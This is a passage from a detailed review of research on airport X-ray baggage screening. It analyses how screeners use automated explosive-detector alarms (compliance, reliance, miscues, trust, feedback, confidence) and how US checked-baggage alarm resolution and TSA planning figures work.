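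Given these numbers, it is also odd that the bag group rejected 46% of the marked bombs but only 18% of the unmarked ones. The frame may have helped by showing screeners where to look in a crowded bag. Or the screeners may have given the alarm more weight than it deserved for electronics, because they knew only the detector's overall rates. Or the experts may have left the frames off bombs that were harder to see.

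### Bombs the detector missed

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the detector's clear verdicts. They still consider it rational to rely on those verdicts, since only 4 of the 338 images without an alarm contained a bomb. In their view, screeners rely on the clear verdict most when the image is too hard for them to judge, which would explain why they passed 82% of the unmarked bombs in bags but only 60% of those in trays.

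The omission errors are clear, but the evidence that reliance on the detector caused them is weaker. A screener may pass an unmarked bomb because there is no alarm or because the bomb is hard to see. Separating these causes would require knowing how often the unaided group missed the same four unmarked bombs. The published comparison between the unaided and tray groups combines all 16 bombs, including those the detector marked.

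Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs. The researchers' margin of error for the bag group's omission errors, 76% to 89%, allows for differences between screeners but not for the chance that these four bombs were unusually hard or easy to detect.

The false-alarm rates are evidence against reliance on the detector's clear verdicts, at least in the tray group. Its screeners rejected 9% of the harmless images without an alarm and 13% of those with one, so their overall rate must lie between the two. That rate was nearly double the unaided group's, so unaided screeners must have rejected roughly 5–7% of harmless images. The tray group therefore rejected harmless images that the detector had cleared more often than unaided screeners rejected harmless images in general. If the tray group had been relying on the clear verdicts, one would expect it to have rejected those images less often.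 Differences between the people in the two groups could explain some of the gap, but random assignment makes a large difference of this kind less likely.

For the bag group, which rejected only 3% of the unmarked harmless images, reliance and a general reluctance to reject anything both remain plausible explanations.

### Harder images or a stricter criterion?

According to Huegli and colleagues, the main difference between the tray and bag groups was how hard the images were to judge. Compliance fell with crowded bags because screeners could not tell whether an alarm was true and, having seen many false alarms, dismissed it. Reliance rose because they also could not tell when the detector had missed a bomb, so they went along with its clear verdict.

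The bag group rejected fewer marked bombs, fewer unmarked bombs and fewer harmless images (framed or not) than the tray group did. Rejecting less often lowers compliance and raises reliance, whatever the screener thinks of the detector. This is a simpler description of the results than one based on trust. If both measures reflected trust, the bag group would have had to trust the detector less than the tray group did when it gave an alarm and more when it gave none. The screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust had no significant relation to either measure.

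Signal detection theory can be used to check whether the bag group was worse at judging alarms or just less willing to reject. The calculation below uses only the marked images, which all contained electronics in both groups. The hit rate is the share of true alarms upheld, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false alarms upheld.

| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
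| True alarms upheld | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms upheld | 13% | 8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Criterion | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z values, so a higher number means more reluctance to reject. By this calculation, the two groups were equally good at telling true alarms from false ones, but the bag group was more reluctant to reject.

These estimates come from group averages, and the average of the screeners' individual d′ values could be different. The result also depends on the difference in false alarms upheld, 13% against 8%, which could be due to chance. If both groups had upheld 10%, d′ would be 1.5 for trays and 1.2 for bags, and the bag group would have been worse at judging alarms after all.

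The result also depends on the measure. With dₐ at s = 0.5, the second measure that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, sensitivity falls by about a fifth, from 0.97 for trays to 0.76 for bags. They think the true value for baggage screening lies between the two measures, but d′ may be more accurate here for two reasons. First, they expect s to approach 1, the value at which dₐ equals d′, when threats are very hard to detect, as these were. Second, if s is low because threats vary in difficulty, it should be higher here because this calculation covers only one kind of threat. Neither reason is conclusive, so a modest loss of sensitivity is quite possible.

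The 2013 experiment supports the account based on difficulty more strongly. Mendes and colleagues found that A′, another measure of sensitivity, fell sharply when laptops stayed in the bags. A stricter criterion can't easily explain that drop. Sterchi and colleagues found that A′ goes down when screeners become readier to reject, so a stricter criterion, which makes them less ready to reject, should have raised it.

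The red frame may explain why the results of the two experiments differ. In 2013, screeners had to find the threat in a crowded bag by themselves, whereas the 2022 calculation covers only images in which a frame already showed them where to look. Clutter may matter less once a screener is looking at the right object.

The bag group's screeners found slightly more knives than the other groups did, and about as many guns, which is a problem for the idea that they were stricter about everything. If their criterion was stricter, it must have been mainly for suspected bombs, where the screener seldom sees anything definite. Huegli and colleagues were surprised by the result for knives and describe the effect as very small.

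Difficulty may also lead to a stricter criterion. Someone who can't judge an image well has to rely on what is usually true, and in this test 34 of 46 alarms were false. With that proportion of false alarms and a d′ of 1.3, a screener would get the most answers right by upholding 44% of the true alarms and 7% of the false ones. The bag group came close to this, upholding 46% and 8%.

That approach makes sense in a test where every mistake counts the same, but not in airport screening. If the problem is the criterion, an airport could tell its screeners to reject bags more readily. With a d′ of 1.3, however, they would have to uphold about half of the false alarms to uphold 90% of the true ones. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every marked bag to secondary search. Changing the criterion instead would require about half as many extra searches, but would still let one marked bomb in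 ten through.

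## Alarms that mark the wrong object

In the electronics experiment, no image with a gun or knife had an alarm, so a screener who recognised a false alarm could safely clear the bag. At a checkpoint, the alarm may mark a harmless object while a knife is elsewhere in the bag. A screener who recognises the marked object as food is right about that object but still has to check the rest of the bag. If the screener stops looking after dismissing the alarm, the knife gets through.

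In 2025, Huegli and colleagues tested whether screeners make this mistake. They recruited 112 cabin-baggage screeners at one international airport and analysed results from 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who hadn't completed the test. Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 colour images, of which 64 contained an IED, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

The simulated detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7% for all screeners. It marked 48 of the 64 IEDs and gave 32 wrong alarms. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the wrong alarms appeared.

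| Images with an alarm | False alarms only | Miscues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IED, correctly marked | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Harmless bag | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Gun elsewhere in the bag | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Knife elsewhere in the bag | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of marked bags with any prohibited article | 60% | 100% | 80% |

In the miscues-only group, every marked bag contained something prohibited, so a screener who noticed the pattern could have rejected them all without judging the alarms. No real detector behaves like this, and Huegli and colleagues consider the group with both kinds of wrong alarm more realistic.

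Before rejecting a bag, screeners had to click on the object they thought was a threat. A click counted as a hit only if it was on the actual threat, and as complying with the alarm only if it was on the object the alarm had marked. If the alarm marked the wrong object and a screener rejected the bag because of its knife, that therefore didn't count as agreeing with the detector.

### Fewer knives found

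Both groups that had miscues found significantly fewer knives than the group that had only ordinary false alarms, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Gun detection was less affected. The miscues-only group found about as many guns as the false-alarms-only group, but the group with both miscues and false alarms found significantly fewer.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the difference to guns being larger than knives and varying less in shape. Muhl-Richardson et al. (2021) likewise describe pistols as fairly uniform targets, mostly metal and with a small range of shapes. A screener may notice a gun before considering the alarm.

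The 8-point loss is an average over all 32 knives, and even in the miscues-only group, half of the knife images had no alarm. If the whole loss came from the half with miscues, a miscue lowered the chance of finding a knife by about 16 points. In the group with both kinds of wrong alarm, only a quarter of the knife images had a miscue, so the same average loss would mean about 32 points per miscue.

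Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues learned to search for something else whenever an alarm looked wrong, and that mixing miscues with ordinary false alarms made this harder to learn. That would explain why each miscue did more harm in the mixed group. But the mixed group also found the fewest guns and had the lowest hit rate for IEDs, though the IED difference was not significant, so its members may just have been slightly weaker screeners. The groups' average hit rates can't show which explanation is right, and comparing marked and unmarked knife images within each group would be a better test.

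The most obvious explanation for the missed knives is that screeners stopped searching too soon. Huegli and colleagues cite radiology research in which people who had found one thing often missed a second, especially if it looked different from the first. They also cite breast cancer screening studies in which computer marks helped radiologists less when the marks were in the wrong place.

Response times in the 2025 experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence against early stopping, because a screener could spend several seconds on the marked object and then save the same time by not searching the rest of the bag. The researchers suggest using eye tracking to test whether screeners stop early.

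Officers at a real checkpoint might also have found some of the missed knives. The experiment counted a miss when a screener accepted an alarm that marked food instead of the knife and clicked on the food. At an airport, that bag would go to secondary search, where an officer who opened it might find the knife.

### A larger effect in students

In *Effects of Automation Failure in a Luggage Screening Task*, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) had students search greyscale baggage images for knives with the help of an automated aid. According to Huegli and colleagues, the aid helped the students when it marked the right place, especially if it was highly reliable, but they missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong place.

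Huegli and colleagues think the colour in their images may have reduced the harm, since it makes prohibited articles easier to spot. Their participants were also professionals, not students. The students' aid was meant to find knives, so a mark in the wrong place misled them about what they were looking for. The airport screeners knew that their detector checked only for explosives, so they had good reason to search for knives themselves.

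An alarm that applies to the whole image can't mark the wrong object. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, a doctoral dissertation (Goh, 2005), compared a green circle around the suspected target with a green border around the entire image. Participants made better use of the circle and spent more time looking at the target when it was circled. A more reliable aid helped them noticeably more only when it used circles. Replacing marks on individual objects with whole-image alarms would therefore prevent alarms from marking the wrong object, but it could make correct alarms less useful.

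### How much miscues matter at a checkpoint

Miscues should be much rarer at an airport than in the experiment. If a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate marks harmless objects as often in bags with knives as in other bags, miscues would occur in 7% of the bags with knives, compared with 50% in the miscues-only group. If the hit rate fell by 16 percentage points on those bags, the overall hit rate for knives would fall by only about 1 point. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would fall by about 3 points.

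However, each miscue could do more harm at a checkpoint than in the experiment, where 24% of the images contained a prohibited item, several times the share at an airport. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to mislead screeners more when threats are rarer. They also acknowledge that many of the effects they found were small and that screeners at other airports might respond differently.

They recommend sending every alarmed bag to secondary search, but they still want screeners to inspect the image for guns, knives and IEDs, because a secondary search may only test for traces of explosive, which won't reveal a knife. A screener who sees a knife in the image can tell the second officer what to look for.

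CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34*, in which two of the same researchers summarise the experiment, gives different advice. It recommends clear instructions to inspect the whole image after an alarm, but does not recommend referring every alarmed bag. It also recommends CT machines, whose lower false-alarm rates should mean fewer miscues.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that telling screeners to look at the whole image would be enough. The researchers had told all the screeners that an alarm might be wrong and that the bag might have a gun or knife elsewhere. The screeners also practised on 66 images with feedback, using a detector that made the same kinds of error as in the test. Those who had miscues still found fewer knives. A firm rule to search the rest of the image might work better than a warning, but the experiment didn't test one.

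### Recognising a wrong alarm

Screeners in all three groups upheld true alarms about equally often, at least 87% of the time, and wrong alarms far less often. The miscues-only group upheld wrong alarms significantly less often than either of the other groups.

Huegli and colleagues take this as a sign that screeners recognised miscues and adapted to them. The clicking rule could more simply explain part of the difference. When the bag contained a gun, a screener could click on the gun and reject the bag without deciding whether the alarm was true. That counts as not complying, just as if the screener had examined the marked object and found it harmless. A harmless bag contains no real threat to click on instead.

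Whatever the reason, low compliance with miscues did not keep screeners from missing knives. A screener who correctly dismisses every miscue but then clears the bag will miss every knife in those bags. Compliance with wrong alarms is therefore a poor measure of safety when the bag may hold another kind of threat.

### Bombs found after a clear verdict

The screeners found 90–93% of the IEDs and the detector found 75%, so the screeners must have found many of the 16 IEDs that it missed. In the false-alarms-only group, the average screener found 93%, or about 59.5 of the 64 IEDs. At most 48 of those were marked, so at least 11.5 were unmarked, which is 72% of the 16. Similarly, at most 16 of the IEDs found were unmarked, so the average screener upheld at least 43.5 of the 48 true alarms.

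| | False alarms only | Miscues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEDs found | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Unmarked IEDs found, at least | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| True alarms upheld, at least | 91% | 89% | 87% |

Screeners rejected no more than about 7% of the harmless bags. Someone who rejected unmarked bags at random at that rate would have found only about one of the 16 IEDs, so indiscriminate rejection does not explain this result.

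In the electronics experiment, by contrast, Huegli and colleagues found that screeners caught only 40% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 18% of those in bags. The most likely reason for the difference is that the electronics hid the bomb parts, whereas the IEDs in the 2025 experiment were not built into electronics.

Being able to see a target's parts seems to matter more than whether targets look alike. Muhl-Richardson et al. describe improvised explosives as much more varied and harder to predict than pistols, yet screeners found nine in ten of the explosives.

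Other differences between the two experiments could explain some of the gap. IEDs appeared in 12% of the images in 2025 but only 4% in the electronics experiment, which may have made the 2025 screeners readier to suspect a bomb. The 2025 results also exclude the seven weakest screeners. But about 11% of the unmarked images contained a prohibited article in both the electronics experiment and the 2025 miscues-only group. Screeners in both therefore had similar reason to keep searching after the system cleared an image, yet the miscues-only group found at least 68% of the unmarked IEDs.

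The results also allow a rough estimate of how often screeners are right when they reject a bag that the detector had cleared. In the miscues-only group, none of the 406 harmless images had an alarm. The average screener rejected at most about 28 of them and found at least 11 unmarked IEDs. Excluding bags with guns and knives, at least 11 out of 39 such rejections, or 28%, were therefore correct.

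At a checkpoint, a far lower share of overrides would uncover an IED. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain simulated IEDs and none contain guns or knives. The detector misses 25 IEDs, and screeners who perform like the miscues-only group find at least 17 of them. They also reject up to about 640 harmless bags that the detector had cleared. In the worst case, about one override in 40 uncovers an IED. The other 39 lead to needless searches, though some of these would be for suspected guns or knives, which screeners have to look for anyway.

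The correct overrides are rare, but even under automatic referral they are the only way to stop those 17 IEDs at this stage. The estimate applies only to complete IEDs with recognisable parts, because the 2025 experiment included no bare explosives.

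## Experience, confidence and trust in the detector

The screeners who found most of the unmarked IEDs had learned in training what bomb parts look like, so people without that training should be worse at judging when to override a machine. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never inspected baggage.

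Everyone searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives, and half of the images contained one. Half of each group worked alone. The other half had an aid that they could switch at any time between off, a red frame around the whole bag, and a red frame around the suspicious object. The aid was right on 75% of the images. It never missed a gun or knife, and its mistakes were false alarms and miscues in equal numbers. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

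| | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons correctly located | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages of d′ and the criterion, so they are approximate.

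The aid significantly improved the students' d′ but not the screeners', though the difference between the two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Even with the aid, the students did much worse than screeners without it.

The aid made the screeners reject bags more readily, so they found more weapons but also raised more false alarms. The screeners' sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.1 when measured by dₐ, which Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting alongside d′, so the conclusion that they gained nothing depends partly on the measure. But some of the extra hits were probably lucky. The hit rate rose by about 8 percentage points and the share of weapons the screeners located rose by only 4, which suggests that in some of those bags they had clicked on a harmless object.

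### Backup for experts, guide for novices?

Both groups mostly kept the aid on and seldom changed its setting. Three of the 15 screeners and none of the students left it off throughout. Among the rest, screeners rejected 76% of the bags that set off an alarm, and students rejected 58%. Screeners passed 96% of the bags the aid cleared, and students passed 88%.

Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to follow the aid more than the screeners. They suggest that screeners could better estimate how reliable the aid was and used it to confirm their own judgement, while students let it guide them. They note in support that compliance rose with stated trust among the students (a correlation of 0.56) but not among the screeners (−0.06). They did not ask participants how they had used the aid, and propose interviews to find out.

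The difference in compliance has a simpler explanation. The aid raised an alarm on every bag with a weapon, so anyone good at finding weapons would reject most of the alarmed bags even without looking at the aid. About 132 images contained a weapon and about 33 harmless ones had a false alarm, so 80% of the alarmed bags held a weapon. Applying the hit and false-alarm rates of the people who worked alone gives the compliance to expect from someone who ignored the aid:

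- screeners: 0.80 × 76% + 0.20 × 6% = 62%
- students: 0.80 × 48% + 0.20 × 11% = 41%

That is a gap of 21 points without any influence from the aid, compared with an actual gap of 18. The same calculation for reliance gives 94% and 89%, close to the actual 96% and 88%. The screeners' greater skill can therefore explain their higher compliance and reliance, which are not evidence that they judged the aid's reliability better.

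The correlations are also weak evidence, because they come from 12 screeners and 15 students. A standard test of the difference between the two groups' correlations gives a p-value of about 0.12. The best support for the idea that the aid guided novices is that students found many more weapons with it.

Guns and knives are also easy targets for professionals. Chavaillaz and colleagues think screeners might let an aid guide them when searching for something harder, such as explosives. But the results for bare explosives in the experiment with three detectors show that trained people can override an alarm even when they need it.

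Comparing screeners with students also does not show whether screeners' alarm decisions improve over years in the job. The screeners in this experiment had at most three years' experience. Huegli and colleagues list comparing experienced and inexperienced screeners as future work.

### False alarms that look like threats

Part of the skill in overriding an alarm is recognising that the marked object is harmless, which is harder with some objects than others. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the marked object's appearance matters. In the study, 120 psychology students searched 256 greyscale images for guns and knives, using an aid that sometimes missed a weapon and sometimes gave a false alarm.

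For half of the students, the false alarms marked objects shaped somewhat like a weapon, such as part of a roller that resembled a gun. For the others, they marked objects such as a plastic box. The researchers also varied the aid's accuracy (91% or 72% of images correct) and gave half of the students a short explanation of why the software fails, stressing that it can mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking threat.

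| Comparison | Sensitivity (d′) | Compliance | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on lookalikes vs other objects | 2.14 vs 2.57 | 79% vs 70% | No significant difference |
| Aid 91% vs 72% accurate | 2.48 vs 2.23 | 82% vs 67% | No significant overall difference |
| Explanation vs none | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1.59 vs 1.37 seconds on images with a weapon |

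The paper's abstract reverses the effect of lookalikes on compliance, but the detailed results are clear about its direction.

Lookalikes mainly caused needless rejections. The published d′ and criterion values imply a false-alarm rate of about 20% with lookalikes and 7% with other objects, while the hit rates were similar, at about 90% and 87%. The paper's text describes the shift in criterion in the opposite direction, but its formula and compliance figures fit this reading. The effect is large considering how mild the resemblance was. When people in a pilot study rated how plausible it was that each marked object was a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 1, lookalikes averaged only 0.40, against 0.25 for the other objects.

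Chavaillaz and colleagues caution designers that a better detector may worsen people's own performance if it makes only errors that resemble real threats, since people may find those errors harder to correct.

The aid's accuracy affected compliance most, but much of that effect comes from the mix of true and false alarms. About 91% of the more accurate aid's alarms were true, compared with 72% of the other's.

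The explanation helped very little. It slowed students down on images with a weapon, and with the less accurate aid it also slowed them on harmless bags, from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. Chavaillaz and colleagues suspect the explanation was too short, and recommend testing longer training with examples and feedback. They also want tests with real screeners before anyone changes procedures based on student results.

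Every true alarm in this experiment marked a gun or a knife. The students therefore never had to judge a true alarm on something that looked harmless, as screeners must when the alarm marks a bare explosive.

### What people say about the machine

A screener's confidence in a decision, trust in the detector and tendency to follow its verdicts are not necessarily related. Confidence is how sure screeners are of their own judgement, and stated trust is how they rate the detector in a questionnaire. Compliance and reliance describe whether they follow its verdicts. Researchers often call these behaviours "behavioural trust". The term implies a link with stated trust, but the screening experiments have found little sign of one.

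Most of the studies used the same 12-item questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "The system is reliable" from 1 to 7. In the electronics experiment, 59 screeners completed it, and Huegli and colleagues found no significant correlation between stated trust and either compliance (−0.11) or reliance (0.14). Correlations of that size would mean that trust accounted for only 1–2% of the differences between screeners, but with so few people, a true correlation of nearly 0.4 with reliance is still possible. The correlation with compliance was negative, the opposite of what one would expect, and screeners who expressed more trust upheld slightly fewer of the true alarms (−0.22, also not significant).

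The miscue experiment had similar results. Average trust was 2.9 out of 7 in the group with only false alarms and 3.0 in both groups with miscues. The difference was not significant, although the groups differed in how often they upheld wrong alarms. All three groups still upheld at least 87% of the true alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the screeners based their trust on how well the detector found IEDs, which was the same for everyone.

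The students in the 2020 experiment expressed the same trust in an aid that was right 91% of the time as in one that was right 72% of the time. They complied less with the worse aid and estimated its accuracy to be lower, so they had noticed the difference. They underestimated both aids' accuracy, by 20 points for the better aid and 10 for the worse one.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) reports a closer match between trust and performance at a simulated subway checkpoint. Students rated three kinds of aid on five aspects of trust. One kind hid every image it judged safe, and students had the least faith in it when it was 70% or 80% accurate and the most when it was 90% accurate. But each accuracy level had only six students, and just one of the 15 comparisons between kinds of aid was significant, about as many as expected by chance.

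To find the screeners who dismiss too many alarms, an airport would therefore have to look at screeners' decisions on bags whose contents it knows, rather than use a trust questionnaire.

### Feedback

Screeners seldom find out whether they were right to clear an alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested whether feedback helps people make better use of alarms. Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged from the length of vertical bars whether each product was faulty. Half of the products were. Working alone, the students reached a d′ of about 1.8.

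They then received a red or green recommendation with each picture. Half of the students got theirs from an aid that was better than they were, with 90% of its alarms true, and the rest from a worse one, with 70% true. During training, everyone learned after each decision whether it was right, but only half of each group continued to get this feedback in the main test.

| | Aid alone (d′) | Student and aid, no feedback | Student and aid, with feedback |
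|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse aid | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. With feedback, they came close to the level they could have reached by always following the aid. Students with the worse aid fell below their own unaided level, and feedback did not prevent this.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance by how far a red recommendation lowered a student's criterion compared with unaided work. This measure does not depend on the mix of alarms. Feedback made students comply more with the aids but did not change their stated trust, so people can learn to use an aid better without saying they trust it more.

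The experiment also tested the common theory that people follow a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Students' confidence in their own decisions did not predict how much they followed the aid. Trust after training correlated with reliance (r = 0.31) but not significantly with compliance. Trust may not have caused the greater reliance, because the figure combines students from both groups, and the better aid led to more trust and more reliance.

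Feedback could have a different effect at a checkpoint. The students learned that the better aid was worth following, because nine in ten of its alarms were true. Nearly all the alarms a screener sees are false, so feedback on every bag would encourage screeners to clear them. Feedback only on bags with test explosives would discourage this, but Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment can't show how well that would work.

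### Are confident overrides more often right?

If screeners were right more often when they felt sure, an airport could let them clear the alarms they were sure were false and search the other flagged bags. None of these screening experiments shows whether confident overrides are more often correct.

Confidence differs between groups and between targets. Chavaillaz and colleagues found that screeners rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 and students at 4.4, in line with how the two groups performed. In the experiment with three detectors, confidence also matched performance across types of explosive. A screener could fit both patterns and still be no more accurate about the alarms they feel sure are false than about other alarms.

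Evidence from outside baggage screening suggests caution in using a person's confidence to judge whether a particular decision is right. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated their confidence in each judgement after guidance from either an AI or a human. More confident participants were more accurate, but participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their own judgements were right. The study measured this with meta-d′, which is zero when confidence doesn't separate a person's correct decisions from their mistakes at all. It averaged 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance.

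The data to answer the question for screeners already exist. In both the electronics and the miscue experiments, screeners rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every image, but Huegli and colleagues did not analyse the ratings in either paper. Based on the published averages, screeners in the electronics experiment dismissed about 2,300 alarms, of which about 370 (16%) were on bombs.

If screeners' confidence predicts their accuracy, that share should be well below 16% among the dismissals they were surest about. If it is still about 16%, letting screeners clear only the alarms they feel sure about would release fewer bombs only because they would clear fewer alarms.

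## Checked baggage: officers who see only the bags that alarm

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged every image, whether or not it had an alarm. US officers who screen checked baggage (the American term for hold baggage) normally see only the bags that set off an alarm.

The arrangement dates from a November 2001 law that created the TSA and required explosives detection machines to scan all checked baggage on US flights by the end of 2002. Most airports use CT scanners for this. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, examined the scanners' false alarms in a 2013 report.

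### From the scanner to the aircraft

*Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage*, committee member John Garrick's appendix to that National Research Council report, describes the screening steps at a typical US airport.

1. The scanner produces a three-dimensional image of the bag or a set of slices through it. The detector checks the contents against criteria set by the TSA.
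2. If nothing matches, the conveyor takes the bag to the aircraft without any officer seeing the image.
3. If something matches, an officer at a screen receives the image and follows a TSA protocol for on-screen resolution. The detector may have marked several objects, and the officer can clear some or all of them. A bag with no alarms left goes to the aircraft.
4. Every other alarmed bag goes to an inspection room. Officers there look at the marked objects or test them for traces of explosive, and release the bag if they find it harmless.
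5. If they can't resolve the alarm, a bomb disposal team takes over.

Officers can release an alarmed bag at two points, but they release it unopened only at the first. At the second, the inspection room, officers can also see an image of the bag. At Punta Gorda, according to Airport Improvement, they scan the bag's tag to call up its CT image before they search the bag.

### Bags that an officer can't clear on screen

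Some bags, which the National Research Council calls exceptions, go to the inspection room without appearing on an officer's screen. They include bags with solid objects that X-rays can't penetrate, bags positioned so that the scanner captured only part of them, and bags that the conveyor system lost track of. On-screen resolution makes sense only if the image is complete and certain to belong to the bag, and exceptions fail one of these conditions. Bags too big for the scanner have no image.

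The conveyor also sets a time limit. Phoenix-Mesa Gateway Airport's *Basis of Design Report* (2024) describes a system due to open in June 2028. After the scanner, alarmed bags will travel for at least 45 seconds (52 or 54, depending on the scanner) before they reach a fork. Bags that an officer has cleared by then will go to the aircraft, and all others will go to inspection. Running out of time doesn't release a bag, and an officer who can't decide may let it go on to a search. Punta Gorda has two such forks, so officers get a second chance to clear a bag remotely. Most of the bags that pass the first fork leave at the second.

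This default is safer than the one in the laboratory. In simulator experiments, the image may disappear after the time limit, but the screener must still choose between clearing and rejecting the bag. Some of the wrong clearances in those experiments could be guesses about bags that would have been searched on a US conveyor.

### What planners assume

Airports use TSA design standards to help size these systems. HSToday carried the TSA's notice that version 8.0 replaces version 7.0, with comments towards a possible version 9.0 due by the end of October 2023. Older systems may follow older versions of the standards, because under version 5.0 of TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015), a project already well into design kept to the version it had started with.

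The Phoenix-Mesa designers worked from version 8.0 and used these figures:

| Planning assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Bags the conveyor system loses track of | 2% |
| Bags with a scanner error | 1% |
| Bags that fit the conveyor but not the scanner | 2% |
| Oversize bags | 2% |
| Screens for on-screen resolution | 1 per scanner, including spares |
| Inspection stations, domestic flights | 4 per scanner, excluding spares |
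| Average time to inspect a bag | 2.9 minutes |

These are assumptions for deciding how much equipment to install, not measurements. Taken literally, they would send up to 7% of bags to inspection, even before counting alarms that officers declined to clear. Punta Gorda reports that staff touch fewer than 1% of bags. Planners have good reason to assume the worst, since a system that is too small backs up on a busy morning. Punta Gorda's figure may also leave out bags that never enter the conveyor system.

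### How many alarms officers clear

The Punta Gorda system, which began operating in February 2026, stops a little over 500 bags in every 10,000, and staff open fewer than 100 of them. These figures imply that officers clear more than four alarms in five without opening the bag.

The true share is probably higher, because some of the bags that staff open are exceptions that no officer had the chance to clear:

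share of alarms cleared = (bags stopped − bags opened) / (bags stopped − exceptions)

If 50 of 500 stopped bags were exceptions, officers would have received 450 alarms and cleared at least 400 of them, or 89%. Both published figures are rounded and come from an interview in a trade magazine, so even "four in five" is approximate.

To judge the officers' skill, an airport would need the share of test bombs they clear, not the share of all alarms.

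### Could staff open every alarmed bag?

The planning figures give a rough estimate of the time that on-screen resolution saves. At 2.9 minutes each, inspecting all 500 alarmed bags would take an officer about 24 hours, while inspecting 100 takes just under 5. Viewing 500 images takes less than 2 hours if officers spend 13 seconds on each, a typical time in one experiment with CT images. On-screen resolution therefore saves about 17 hours for every 10,000 bags, if the detector raises alarms as rarely as Punta Gorda's does.

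Whether the inspection room can cope at peak times matters more to an airport. Phoenix-Mesa expects one scanner to process up to 654 bags an hour, and its four inspection stations could handle about 84 of them, or 13%. The planners expect 6.5% of bags to be exceptions, too big for the scanner, or unidentified and needing to go through again. If staff had to handle all of these, the room would still have space for alarms on a little over 6% of bags.

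At Punta Gorda's alarm rate of about 5%, four stations might be just enough to open every alarmed bag. At 15%, seven would be needed. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) cites the 15% rate for CT scanners, from a source published in 2015.

This calculation combines one airport's alarm rate with another's floor plan, and it leaves no spare capacity for when bags arrive in bunches. But it suggests that automatic referral, which researchers have discussed mainly for cabin baggage, is no longer clearly impractical for checked baggage where alarms are rare. Staff would still have to open at least five times as many bags, without the passengers there to explain the contents.

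### Records that nobody brought together

The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council to find ways of reducing false alarms. The council's committee found that TSA systems had many ways of recording false alarms and their causes, but nobody collected or analysed the records comprehensively. The committee heard estimates of the overall false-alarm rate from the government, airport operators and manufacturers, but it couldn't obtain hard figures for much else, including the share of bags that were exceptions.

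Without such figures, the committee could name the broad causes of false alarms but couldn't tell how much each contributed. An alarm caused by faulty hardware or a badly reconstructed image looked the same in the data as one caused by the software's material criteria. The committee also couldn't work out how many staff the false alarms required. The TSA estimated that each percentage point on the false-alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

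The TSA knew that false-alarm rates at airports could be substantially higher than in certification tests. It had prioritized detection and accepted the resulting false alarms. The committee warned that false alarms could also weaken security, because officers busy with them have less time for other work and may come to expect every alarm to be false.

Garrick's appendix proposes a way to put the records to use. It follows a bag through every decision point to each possible ending, such as release by the detector, release by the officer at the screen, release after inspection, or a call to the bomb disposal team. How often bags reach an ending depends on the share that take each turn on the way. For clearance on screen,

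bags cleared per hour = bags scanned per hour × share that alarm × share of alarms cleared

The expected cost of the whole system is the frequency of each outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all outcomes. An airport could then compare, say, a better detector with a better protocol for officers. Garrick thought the screening process was simple enough to yield high-quality data on false alarms, but saw no sign that anyone had a data system broad enough to provide it. Extending the method to real bombs would be harder because there is no meaningful data for some of the probabilities or for the cost of a bomb on board.

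The committee gathered its evidence in 2008 and 2009, so its criticism describes the TSA of that time. Automatic records can still be misleading, as a 2023 case shows. The TSA gave the Phoenix-Mesa planners field data that put peak demand at 55 bags in ten minutes. Phoenix-Mesa Gateway Airport rejected the figure as too low because the data left out bags piling up at the ticket counters, waiting for a scanner. The planners calculated a peak of 82 from the flight schedule. The TSA's records counted bags, not false alarms, but anyone calculating an alarm rate per bag from field data would need to check for similar omissions.

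### Flat images and three-dimensional ones

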